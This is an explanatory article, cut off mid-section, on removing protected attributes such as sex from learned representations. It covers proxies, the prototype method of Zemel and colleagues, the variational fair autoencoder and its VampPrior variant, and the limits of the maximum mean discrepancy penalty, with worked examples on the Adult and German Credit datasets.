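# Removing protected attributes from learned representations with variational autoencoders: how it works and how it fails

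## What problem is this meant to solve, and why is deleting the sensitive column not enough?

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that rewrite data about people to remove all information about a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or age, while keeping as much other information as possible. These methods turn each person's record into a short list of numbers, called a code. Anyone making predictions about these people then trains a model on the codes instead of the records. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the approach, and *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) rebuilt it on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it.

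The typical user is a lender that wants to predict who will repay, or an employer that wants to rank job applicants. Partly for legal reasons, they do not want their predictions to depend on sex. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) summarises US anti-discrimination law for lenders as recognising two harms: disparate treatment, where a decision rests on a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking process gives groups different outcomes. Deleting the sex column before training, known as fairness through unawareness, usually fails because other columns, called proxies, correlate with it.

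We write $s$ for the sensitive attribute, $x$ for a person's recorded features, $y$ for the label (the outcome to predict), $\hat y$ for the model's prediction, and $z$ for the code.

### How a model finds sex in the other columns

Suppose a lender has 2,000 past applications, half of them from women, and has deleted the sex column. Two columns remain. One records whether the applicant has ever worked part time, which is true of 60% of the women and 20% of the men. The other records whether the applicant's occupation is on a list that includes nursing and primary teaching, which is true of 40% of the women and 5% of the men. Within each sex, the two columns are unrelated. The past loan officers ignored both columns and approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

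| Part-time work | Listed occupation | Women | Men | Share who are women | Past approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 240 | 10 | 96% | 40.8% |
| yes | no | 360 | 190 | 65% | 46.9% |
| no | yes | 160 | 40 | 80% | 44.0% |
| no | no | 240 | 760 | 24% | 55.2% |

An applicant with a "yes" in both columns has a 96% chance of being a woman. By Bayes' rule, the odds start at 1 to 1, part-time work multiplies them by 3 (0.60/0.20), and the occupation multiplies them by 8 (0.40/0.05), giving 24 to 1. Guessing "woman" whenever there is at least one "yes", and "man" otherwise, is correct for 1,520 of the 2,000 applicants, or 76%, compared with 70% using the better column alone.

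The lender's model never has to make that guess explicitly. It fits past approvals, so it ends up estimating the last column of the table. If the lender then approves everyone whose estimated chance is above 50%, only the bottom row gets loans, which means 76% of the men and 24% of the women. The loan officers' gap was 20 percentage points and the model's is 52, with no sex column anywhere in the data. (With the column left in, the same rule would approve every man and no woman, so deleting it did do something.)

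Sharma measures the strength of a proxy by the multiplier in this calculation, the Bayes factor. A fixed cut-off on the probability would treat groups unevenly, because a feature needs a Bayes factor of 19 to make membership 95% certain when the group is half the population, but about 614 when it is 3%. Sharma also adopts a distinction from earlier work between simple proxies, which are single features, and complex proxies, which are sets of features that together reveal the attribute. Complex proxies are harder to detect by reviewing columns one at a time.

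Real data behave much like the toy example. The standard test bed is Adult, a set of US census-survey records in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a bank that deletes sex from Adult and trains a decision tree on the rest to decide on loans. The tree's first split is on the relationship column, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, measured the effect of deletion on a logistic regression. Men were 2.39 times as likely as women to get a prediction of high income when the sex column was included, and 1.95 times as likely when it was removed. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, found that removing the column left accuracy and the ratio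 between the groups almost unchanged. How much deletion helps evidently depends on the model and on how the data are prepared, but neither result comes close to equal treatment.

Deleting the proxies as well would discard useful information, because proxies are often good predictors for legitimate reasons. In Sharma's example, the length of an applicant's credit history is relevant to repayment but also reveals age. In the Adult dataset, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, found sex directly linked to education and weekly working hours, both of which are useful for predicting income. They warn that removing every correlated feature might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data. A learned transformation aims to remove the part of each feature that reveals $s$ and keep the rest.

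### A trusted party makes the codes

Zemel and colleagues divided the work between an impartial party and vendors. The impartial party, which may see $s$, learns a mapping from people's records to codes. The vendors receive only the codes and train whatever classifiers they need. Earlier work by Cynthia Dwork (also an author of the 2013 paper) and others proposed this split, but that scheme needed someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and it could not encode a person who was not in the original data. The 2013 method learns its mapping from data and can apply it to people outside that data.

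Its codes are simple. The method places $K$ prototypes, which are invented "typical people", among the real records, and assigns each person to the prototypes with probabilities that fall off with distance. Those $K$ probabilities are the code. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$L = A_z\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|M_k^{+}-M_k^{-}\right| \;+\; A_x\sum_n (x_n-\hat x_n)^2 \;+\; A_y\,L_y$$

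Here $M_k^{+}$ is the average probability that members of the protected group are assigned to prototype $k$, and $M_k^{-}$ is the same average for everyone else. The first term is zero when the two averages match for every prototype. The middle term measures how badly the codes reconstruct the records, and $L_y$ measures how badly they predict the label. On Adult, with sex as $s$, the largest remaining difference between the two averages for any prototype was 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues also tested the codes on a task they were not trained for, by removing age from the inputs, training the codes with income as the label, and then predicting age from them. Compared with a linear predictor that used the raw features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the difference between the sexes in positive predictions fell by more than 97%.

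*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gives an example in which the data producer could be a credit bureau, the data user a bank, and the regulator a government authority. The bank wants accurate predictions and may have little interest in fairness, so the scheme gives responsibility for fairness to another party. The bureau doesn't need the bank's labels, which matters because a bank's record of past loans is proprietary. *FARE* (2022), a later paper on representations with fairness guarantees, aims to prevent discrimination even by a data user that ignores fairness or actively wants to discriminate.

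This division of labour is the main argument for the approach. A single organisation that makes its own decisions has other options. If it may use $s$ at decision time, it can adjust its finished predictions separately for each group, a method that Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) describe as provably optimal in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. In their view, the separation between producer and user is the only advantage unique to fair representations.

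### What independence would buy

The argument behind the scheme is short. Write $q(z\mid s)$ for the group code distribution, meaning the distribution of codes over all members of one group, and suppose it is the same for both groups. A vendor picks any function $h$ that turns a code into a probability of a positive decision. Then

$$P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)=\int h(z)\,q(z\mid s=0)\,dz=\int h(z)\,q(z\mid s=1)\,dz=P(\hat y=1\mid s=1).$$

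If $z$ is independent of $s$, so is every prediction that a model $h$ computes from $z$ alone. This holds whatever $h$ predicts, whether it is a linear rule or a large neural network, and whatever its owner intends.

A similar guarantee holds when the codes are only nearly independent of the protected attribute. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, use the fact that processing data cannot make two groups easier to tell apart. The two groups' predictions therefore differ by no more than their codes do, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any one set of codes. If no set of codes is more than 3 percentage points more likely among men than among women, no vendor using only those codes can produce prediction rates that differ between men and women by more than 3 points.

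Both versions of the argument apply only when the codes are used alone, so they don't cover a bank that joins the codes to its own customer files. They also require the true distributions to match, which a producer can check only with the data and tools it has. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that users may recover the attribute if their models are more powerful than the ones the producer used to hide it.

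Independence gives demographic parity, which means each group receives positive predictions at the same rate. The demographic parity gap measures how far a predictor is from parity.

$$\Delta_{DP}=\left|P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)\right|$$

It is one fairness definition among more than twenty, by Le Quy and colleagues' count, and it has known weaknesses. An employer can satisfy it at the interview stage, as Zemel and colleagues note, by deliberately inviting unqualified members of the protected group and then rejecting them. The definition also ignores the true labels. Equalized odds takes these into account, and asks that people with the same true label have the same chance of a positive prediction whichever group they belong to:

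$$P(\hat y=1\mid s=0,\,y=c)=P(\hat y=1\mid s=1,\,y=c)\quad\text{for } c=0 \text{ and } c=1.$$

These two definitions conflict whenever the groups have different base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Zhao and Gordon report base rates in Adult of 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so a perfect predictor would satisfy equalized odds but have a demographic parity gap of 0.197. More generally, suppose a predictor satisfies equalized odds, with a positive rate of $t$ among true high earners and $f$ among everyone else. In a group with base rate $b$, it makes positive predictions at the rate $f+(t-f)\,b$, so its gap on Adult is $0.197\,(t-f)$. The gap is zero only if $t=f$, which means the predictor cannot tell high earners from low earners. Requiring $z$ to be independent of $s$ therefore means choosing demographic parity and, on data like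 these, giving up equalized odds for any predictor that can tell the two apart.

To say how far a code is from independence one needs a measure, and the usual one is mutual information:

$$I(z;s)=\sum_{s}\int p(z,s)\,\log\frac{p(z,s)}{p(z)\,p(s)}\,dz$$

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the code reduces uncertainty about the attribute. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and any amount above zero is leakage. For an attribute with two equally common values, it can be at most 1 bit. In the loan example above, the two seemingly harmless columns together carry about 0.24 bits of information about sex.

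With codes of many dimensions nobody can compute this integral exactly, so researchers mostly use probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict $s$ from $z$ after the encoder is finished and frozen. If it beats guessing, that proves leakage. A probe that does no better than guessing is evidence that the attribute is gone, but it may simply have been too weak to detect it. McNamara and colleagues add that an interested party can have a perverse incentive to choose a weak probe. The accuracy of guessing also depends on the sizes of the groups. Zemel and colleagues, who probed their codes with a linear predictor, took 50% as the floor, but Zhao and Gordon put men at 67.3% of Adult, so a probe that always answers "man" already scores 67%.

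### The three datasets

Zemel and colleagues tested their method on Adult, German Credit and a hospital dataset from the Heritage Health Prize, a data-science competition. Louizos and colleagues used the same three datasets, and much of the later literature uses at least one of them.

| Dataset | Records | Label | $s$ in Zemel and colleagues | $s$ in Louizos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
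| Adult | 45,222 (48,842 before removing incomplete ones) | income above $50,000 | sex | age |
| German Credit | 1,000 | good or bad credit | age | sex |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | any days in hospital in a given year | age over 65 | age |

The upper two rows disagree about which attribute is protected in Adult, which makes results harder to compare. This may be an error in description rather than a different experiment, since Louizos and colleagues reuse the earlier paper's data splits and also misdescribe Adult's label as whether an account holder has more than $50,000 in the account. Later papers use either sex or age, and some use race. A probe's accuracy on Adult is hard to interpret without knowing which attribute it predicts, because always guessing the larger group is right about 67% of the time for sex but 77.5% for age, under the common split into people aged 25 to 60 and everyone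 else.

In the Adult dataset, the base rate of high income is 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. Weighted by the shares of men and women, these give an overall rate of 0.246. Le Quy and colleagues report one high earner for every 3.03 others, which is a similar rate of 0.248. The size of the gap between the sexes depends partly on the $50,000 threshold for high income. According to *Retiring Adult* (2021), $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 and the 89th percentile among women. A rule that predicts a low income for every woman is therefore right about 89% of the time, and an ordinary logistic regression is 92.7% accurate on women, compared with 85% overall.

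German Credit has a worse defect, because a single column combines sex with marital status. Its records describe people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) explains that one value in this column covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so sex cannot be recovered from the data. The original documentation got this wrong, and experiments that "remove sex" from German Credit are removing something else. Adult records sex more cleanly, but Fabris and colleagues call its prediction task contrived. Lenders do not decide loans by predicting whether someone earned $50,000 in 1994. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism about sweeping real-world claims based on these benchmarks, and the advice applies to most of the numbers in this field.

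### The ordinary variational autoencoder

Prototypes are crude codes. Zemel and colleagues ended their paper by asking for richer ones, with many dimensions that vary together, and the variational autoencoder provides them. Two 2014 papers introduced it, one by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling and the other by Danilo Rezende and colleagues. In its ordinary form it has nothing to do with fairness. It consists of two neural networks that train together, an encoder that compresses $x$ into $z$ and a decoder that rebuilds $x$ from $z$.

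1. The encoder reads $x$ and outputs two numbers for each dimension of the code, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Together they define a bell-shaped cloud of possible codes for this person, $q(z\mid x)=\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$.
2. The program draws one code from the cloud. Drawing directly would block training, because one cannot differentiate through a random draw to find out how $\mu$ and $\sigma$ should change. The reparameterisation trick avoids this. The program draws noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, which has no adjustable parts, and sets $z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$. The code is still random, but it is now a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
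3. The decoder reads $z$ and outputs a distribution over records, $p(x\mid z)$. For yes-or-no columns this is simply a probability of "yes" in each.
4. The program scores the result, and both networks shift their weights slightly in the direction that improves the score.

The score is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Ideally one would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to the actual record, but this would require adding up over every possible code. The ELBO is a quantity that never exceeds it and that one can estimate from a single draw:

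$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation on the left is the reconstruction term. If a person has never married and the decoder gives that answer a probability of 0.9, the marital-status column contributes $\log 0.9=-0.11$, compared with $-0.69$ at a probability of 0.5. Better codes bring the total closer to zero.

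The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It compares the person's cloud with the prior $p(z)$, which is the same standard normal distribution for everybody. In each dimension it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. A cloud with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ has zero divergence and carries no information about the person. Moving the mean to 1 and halving the width raises the divergence to 0.82. Training therefore puts a fact about someone into the code only if the fact improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the divergence.

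After training, the producer can set the decoder aside and share the codes. But the ELBO contains no term for $s$, and sex takes at most one bit to store and helps reconstruct many columns, including "husband" and "wife". Training an ordinary variational autoencoder therefore favors keeping sex in the code, even if the producer deleted the sex column beforehand. The variational fair autoencoder's first step is to give $s$ to the decoder separately, so that $z$ no longer has to carry it.

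## How does the variational fair autoencoder work?

The variational fair autoencoder is based on the assumption that two independent sources produce each record: the sensitive attribute $s$, which the data contain, and a hidden code $z$, which represents everything else about the person.

$$z\sim p(z),\qquad x\sim p_\theta(x\mid z,s)$$

Louizos and colleagues train a decoder $p_\theta(x\mid z,s)$ to produce a record $x$ from its code $z$ and the protected attribute $s$, and an encoder $q_\phi(z\mid x,s)$ to infer the code from the record and $s$, where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the networks' weights. Because both networks receive $s$ as an input, this is a conditional variational autoencoder. As in the ordinary model, the prior $p(z)$ is the same for everyone, so within the model $z$ is independent of $s$ by construction.

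### Why the decoder receives the attribute

Suppose men in the data work 42 hours a week on average and women 36, with the same spread around each average. An encoder that receives $s$ can store just the difference between a person's hours and their group's average. For someone who works 40 hours, it stores +4 if they are a woman and −2 if they are a man. The decoder also receives $s$, so it can add the right average back and recover 40 in both cases. The stored numbers have the same distribution in both groups, and no information about hours is lost. Similarly, for the "husband" and "wife" values in Adult, the code only has to record that the person is married.

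The training objective is the ELBO with $s$ added to both networks:

$$\log p(x\mid s)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x,s)}\big[\log p(x\mid z,s)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

This small change alters which information is worth storing. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, derive identities for both terms. Averaged over the data, and with the chain rule for mutual information applied to the divergence, they read

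$$\text{reconstruction}=I(x;z\mid s)-H(x\mid s)-D,$$

$$\text{divergence}=I(x;z\mid s)+I(z;s)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

$H(x\mid s)$ is the uncertainty about a record that remains once $s$ is known, which training cannot change. $D$ measures how far the decoder's output is from the true distribution of records given $z$ and $s$, and $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole population. Subtracting one line from the other gives

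$$\text{ELBO}=-H(x\mid s)-D-I(z;s)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

So the bound already penalizes the leakage $I(z;s)$ with a weight of one. The best score requires zero leakage if the decoder is perfect, but with an imperfect decoder, some leakage can reduce $D$ enough to offset the penalty.

Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, tested this mechanism without any further penalty. They used MNIST, 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and treated the digit as $s$, so an ideal code would keep only the handwriting style. A classifier recovered the digit from the code 97.1% of the time when neither the encoder nor the decoder received $s$, 84.1% when only the decoder did, and 75.1% when both did. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Conditioning on $s$ helps, but it is far from enough by itself,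 at least on images where $s$ affects nearly every pixel.

### Why the label comes in

Another problem is that the term $I(x;z\mid s)$, which measures how much information the code carries about the record beyond what $s$ provides, has cancelled out of the last formula. Song and colleagues likewise note that the variational autoencoder's objective has no built-in preference for informative codes. The label $y$ is also not part of $x$, so nothing in the bound favours information about $y$ over other information.

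Louizos and colleagues worried about this most when $s$ and $y$ correlate, as sex and income do in Adult. Removing $s$ then also removes part of what predicts the label, and they warn that the remaining code could be random or degenerate with respect to $y$. Their remedy is to bring the label into training through another layer of hidden variables:

$$y\sim \mathrm{Cat}(y),\quad z_2\sim p(z_2),\quad z_1\sim p_\theta(z_1\mid z_2,y),\quad x\sim p_\theta(x\mid z_1,s)$$

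$\mathrm{Cat}$ is a categorical distribution, which for a yes-or-no label is a weighted coin flip. The code that replaces the record is now $z_1$. The label helps to generate it, and $z_2$ accounts for whatever variation in $z_1$ the label does not explain. The inference side factorises as

$$q_\phi(z_1,z_2,y\mid x,s)=q_\phi(z_1\mid x,s)\;q_\phi(y\mid z_1)\;q_\phi(z_2\mid z_1,y).$$

Each factor is a separate network. The encoder $q(z_1\mid x,s)$ produces the code, $q(y\mid z_1)$ predicts the label from the code alone, and $q(z_2\mid z_1,y)$ infers $z_2$ from the code and the label. Of the three, only the encoder receives $s$ directly.

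For a record with a known label, the bound becomes (leaving out a constant for the label's prior)

$$\mathcal L_s=\mathbb E\big[\log p(x\mid z_1,s)+\log p(z_1\mid z_2,y)-\log q(z_1\mid x,s)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_2\mid z_1,y)\,\|\,p(z_2)\big)\big].$$

The term $\log p(x\mid z_1,s)$ is the usual reconstruction score, and the divergence keeps $z_2$ close to a standard normal. The important change is that the two middle terms compare each person's code with a distribution that depends on the label, whereas the ordinary model compares it with one fixed prior. High earners' codes can therefore occupy a different region from everyone else's without a penalty, which is how information about $y$ gets into the code. Information about $s$ can get in the same way, because if more men than women are high earners, the two sexes' codes will be distributed differently.

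### Missing labels and the label loss

The two-layer design extends a model from *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014), which was built to learn from datasets in which only a few records have labels. When a label is missing, the model fills it in with its own prediction $q(y\mid z_1)$. For a yes-or-no label, it can compute the label-dependent terms once for each answer and average them, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the classifier gives a 70% chance of high income, the terms for high income get a weight of 0.7 and those for low income get 0.3. Another divergence term keeps these predictions close to the label's prior. Louizos and colleagues call the resulting bound $\mathcal L_u$. They used it on Amazon product reviews, where they treated the labels for one product category as missing.

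The classifier $q(y\mid z_1)$ appears in $\mathcal L_u$ but not in $\mathcal L_s$, since a known label needs no prediction. Without a correction, it would learn nothing from the labelled records. Kingma and colleagues therefore added an ordinary classification loss with weight $\alpha$, and the fair autoencoder keeps it. (The 2015 paper prints this term with the wrong sign for an objective that training maximises. The 2018 follow-up described below has it right.)

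The justification for this term is disputed. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) criticises it as a heuristic that neither the generative model nor the inference model justifies. Kingma and colleagues had argued that it can be derived by also treating the label frequencies as unknown and giving them a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior over proportions. For the fair autoencoder, this dispute matters less than the effect of the label loss, which is to reward any information in $z_1$ that predicts $y$, including information that does so through $s$.

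Louizos and colleagues train the whole model jointly, whereas Kingma and colleagues first trained a feature extractor and then a label model on the extracted features. An extractor trained alone with $s$ would again run into the problem of degenerate codes, and a label model added afterwards could not restore the information the extractor had discarded. In joint training, the label's gradients affect which information the encoder keeps.

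### The full objective, one minibatch at a time

The last ingredient is a penalty on the difference between the groups' codes. The complete objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{\text{labelled}}\mathcal L_s+\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\mathcal L_u+\alpha\sum_{\text{labelled}}\mathbb E\big[\log q(y\mid z_1)\big]-\beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{MMD}}\big(Z_{s=0},Z_{s=1}\big).$$

Here $Z_{s=0}$ and $Z_{s=1}$ are the $z_1$ codes of the two groups, and $\ell_{\mathrm{MMD}}$ is the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between two samples. Independence between $z_1$ and $s$ means that the codes have the same distribution in every group, so this penalty compares whole groups, unlike the ELBO terms, which are computed for each person separately. For an attribute with more than two values, the penalty compares each group with the pooled population. The 2015 paper gives this extension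 and includes an experiment on face photographs with five lighting directions as $s$, although Song and colleagues describe the method as limited to two groups.

In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) call the penalty somewhat ad hoc but concede that it works quite well in practice. The penalty does not follow from the generative model, which already assumes independence.

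The training step described below uses the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute $s$. The 2015 paper gives the attribute as age, but this looks like a mistake, because its plot of the Adult codes is coloured by sex and Moyer and colleagues also take the attribute to be sex.

1. The program draws 100 records at random, with their labels and sexes. On average about 67 are men.
2. The encoder reads each person's $x$ and $s$ and outputs a cloud with 50 dimensions, from which the program draws the code $z_1$.
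3. The classifier reads $z_1$ and outputs a probability of high income. The log-probability of the true label, times $\alpha$, goes into the score.
4. The upper encoder reads $z_1$ and the true label and outputs a cloud for $z_2$. The program computes this cloud's divergence from the standard normal with the exact formula and draws one $z_2$.
5. The upper decoder reads $z_2$ and the label and outputs a distribution for $z_1$. The score rises if the code from step 2 is likely under this distribution, relative to its likelihood under the encoder's own cloud.
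6. The lower decoder reads $z_1$ and $s$ and outputs a probability of "yes" for every column of the record, all of which are binary after preprocessing. The log-probability of the actual record goes into the score.
7. The program separates the 100 codes by sex, computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets, and subtracts it with weight $\beta$.
8. An optimiser called Adam adjusts the weights of all five networks together to raise the total.

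Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, found that one draw per data point is sufficient when the minibatch is large enough, and gave 100 as an example size. The errors from individual draws largely average out across the minibatch. The group penalty has fewer draws to average over, since a typical minibatch from Adult contains only about 33 women.

The networks are small by any standard. Each encoder and decoder has a single hidden layer, and the classifier is a plain logistic regression.

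| Setting | Adult | Heritage Health | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units, encoder for $z_1$ and decoder for $x$ | 100 | 300 | 60 |
| Hidden units, encoder for $z_2$ and decoder for $z_1$ | 100 | 150 | 60 |
| Dimensions of $z_1$ and of $z_2$ | 50 each | 50 each | 30 each |
| Minibatch size | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Label weight $\alpha$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Louizos and colleagues kept $\alpha$ low on these datasets because $s$ and $y$ correlate. On the face photographs, where lighting doesn't help identify the person, they set $\alpha$ to 200. They multiplied the group penalty by the minibatch size to match the scale of the rest of the objective. They chose the additional weight $\beta$ on a validation set, but didn't state how they balanced accuracy against invariance. Anyone who reuses the method has to choose that balance, which largely determines the kind of code the model learns.

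### What the encoder needs in use

The encoder takes $s$ as an input, so whoever produces the codes still needs the attribute after training, and must know each new applicant's sex before encoding their record. Moyer and colleagues point out that obtaining the attribute may require expensive human labelling, be impossible, or be legally inadvisable. Their own encoder takes only $x$ as input, and their method needs $s$ only during training.

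Leaving $s$ out of the encoder, however, limits how it can remove group differences. In the working-hours example, an encoder without $s$ cannot subtract the right group average because it has no input identifying the group. It has to use features that are already similar across groups, or make the others less precise. In Wang and colleagues' test on digits, withholding $s$ from the encoder raised the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 84.1%.

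Including $s$ equalises the groups, but it may conflict with a legal ban on disparate treatment. Two applicants with identical records but different sexes get different codes, as the two people working 40 hours did, and may therefore get different decisions.

Louizos and colleagues give the predictor a random sample from the encoder's output distribution rather than its mean, $\mu$. The mean is the least noisy summary of the person, but they found that the extra noise helps make the code invariant to the protected attribute.

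Suppose that in one dimension the encoder's mean is 0.1 for every man and −0.1 for every woman. A probe given the means can identify everyone's sex. But if each code is drawn from a normal distribution around the mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups are the same size, the best possible probe given a single draw is right only 54% of the time. This protection depends on there being just one draw per person. A vendor who could request 100 codes for the same person and average them would be right 84% of the time. The randomness can also make decisions about applicants inconsistent, since someone near the cut-off could be accepted on one draw and rejected on the next.

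Similarly, Cerrato and colleagues prove that a network without randomness preserves all the information about $s$ in its input if its activation functions are one-to-one, as tanh and the sigmoid are. The theorem assumes unlimited numerical precision and weights that never map two different records to the same point. It applies to an encoder's means but not to its samples, which contain added noise.

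*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) departs from the 2015 practice. It trains a similar model, with a variational autoencoder's loss and a maximum mean discrepancy penalty, to produce a one-dimensional code, but then uses the mean, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its networks use the leaky ReLU activation function, and Cerrato and colleagues say their theorem extends to it. A penalty computed on noisy samples during training doesn't guarantee anything about the means, so anyone who releases means should at least run the probes on them.

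### A richer prior

Autoencoders with several layers of hidden variables often end up with inactive variables, whose distributions match the prior for every person and so carry no information. In the 2015 model, the upper layer, $z_2$, is at risk because it receives the record $x$ only through $z_1$. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (Botros and Tomczak, 2018) connects $z_2$ to the record directly, replacing $q(z_2\mid z_1,y)$ with $q(z_2\mid x)$.

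They also replace the standard normal prior on $z_2$. Tomczak and Welling (2017), in *VAE with a VampPrior*, had argued that a single bell curve around zero is too restrictive, since it pulls everybody's cloud towards the same place and leaves few dimensions in use. The prior that maximises the ELBO is the average of the clouds of all the people in the training data. Computing that average at every step would be very expensive, however, and it can lead to overfitting. The VampPrior, short for "variational mixture of posteriors", approximates it with a much smaller number $K$ of invented records $u_1,\dots,u_K$, called pseudo-inputs:

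$$p(z_2)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_\phi(z_2\mid u_k)$$

Training adjusts the pseudo-inputs along with the network weights. The pseudo-inputs resemble the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, but they shape only the prior, and each person's code is still a point in a continuous space. This prior can have many peaks, so the codes for different kinds of people can occupy different regions instead of clustering around the origin.

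Botros and Tomczak compared the versions on Adult and German Credit, with the same data splits and network sizes as in 2015. All rows below use the maximum mean discrepancy penalty. The gap is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, in percentage points.

| Model | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | German accuracy | German gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 model | 81.3% | 2.5 | 72.7% | 0.6 |
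| New upper encoder, normal prior | 81.0% | 8.6 | 74.2% | 7.2 |
| New upper encoder, VampPrior | 82.2% | 3.3 | 74.4% | 1.6 |

The new encoder made the gap much larger, and the new prior, VampPrior, reversed most of that increase. Compared with the 2015 model, the final version gains one or two points of accuracy but has a slightly larger gap on both datasets. Botros and Tomczak conclude that the VampPrior version offers the best trade-off, but the results are weak evidence of an improvement because they have no error bars and German Credit has only 1,000 records.

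Their variant has a clearer advantage when the sensitive attribute is mostly missing. They added a network $q(s\mid x)$ to infer the attribute and trained with $s$ known for only 5% of the records. On Adult, with the same penalty and nearly equal accuracy, the gap was 6.1 points for their variant and 8.1 for the 2015 model with the same extension. They also tried a penalty based on mutual information, which did better in this setting than the one based on maximum mean discrepancy.

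*VampPrior Unleashed* (Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) identifies a design flaw in the VampPrior. One network sets the width of both the individual clouds and the prior's components, but good reconstruction needs narrow clouds, while a prior that covers the population needs wide components. Giving each component its own adjustable width improved the fit on image data and narrowed the individual clouds. Stirn and colleagues worked with images and single-cell biology, not with fairness. In a fair autoencoder, narrower clouds around $z_1$ would help reconstruction but remove some of the noise that helps to hide $s$.

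## What does the maximum mean discrepancy penalty measure, and what can it miss?

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from statistics, where it is used to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. A low value in training is reliable evidence that the two groups' codes are distributed alike only if the user has chosen a suitable similarity function and the minibatch has enough people from each group.

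### Average features and kernel averages

Choose a function $\psi$ that turns a code into a list of features. Average the features over each group, and take the squared distance between the two averages:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MMD}}=\Big\|\frac1{n_0}\sum_{i}\psi(z_i)-\frac1{n_1}\sum_{j}\psi(z'_j)\Big\|^2$$

Here $z_i$ are the $n_0$ codes of one group and $z'_j$ the $n_1$ codes of the other. Expanding the square leaves only products of the form $\psi(z)\cdot\psi(z')$. A kernel $k(z,z')$ is a function that gives this product directly, so nobody has to compute the features. The penalty becomes

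$$\ell_{\mathrm{MMD}}=A+B-2C,$$

where $A$ is the average of $k$ over pairs within the first group, $B$ is the same average within the second group, and $C$ is the average over pairs with one member from each. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(z,z')=e^{-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2}$. It equals 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by $\gamma$. (Many papers write $\gamma$ as $1/2\sigma^2$ and call $\sigma$ the bandwidth, so a large $\gamma$ is a narrow bandwidth.) If both groups have the same distribution, a woman's code is on average as similar to the men's codes as to other women's, and the three averages cancel.

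The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012). There, MMD is the largest difference between the two samples' averages that any function in a class set by the kernel can produce. For the Gaussian kernel, the class contains only smooth functions of limited size, so MMD is like the score of a probe whose answer can't change abruptly. A yes-or-no decision with a sharp cut-off lies outside the class, so a small MMD doesn't bound the demographic parity gap the way a small total variation distance does.

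### Why matching means is not enough

With $\psi(z)=z$, the penalty is the squared distance between the groups' mean codes. Suppose every man's code is 0 and the women's codes are −1 or +1 with equal probability. The means are equal, so the penalty is zero, yet the code reveals everyone's sex. *A Deterministic Sampling Method via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Flow with Adaptive Kernel* (2021) notes that a second-order polynomial kernel adds only the variance to the comparison. If the women's codes are still −1 or +1, but the men's are 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each, both groups have mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty with this kernel is then zero, although the code still reveals everyone's sex. The Gaussian kernel with $\gamma=0.5$ gives a squared MMD of 0.15 for the same two groups.

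Louizos and colleagues made the same criticism of the 2013 prototype method. If one group's probabilities for a prototype were all 0 or 1 and the other group's were all in between, but their averages were equal, the method's penalty would be zero even though the probabilities still contained information about $s$.

The Gaussian kernel avoids this because its features are cosine waves of every frequency:

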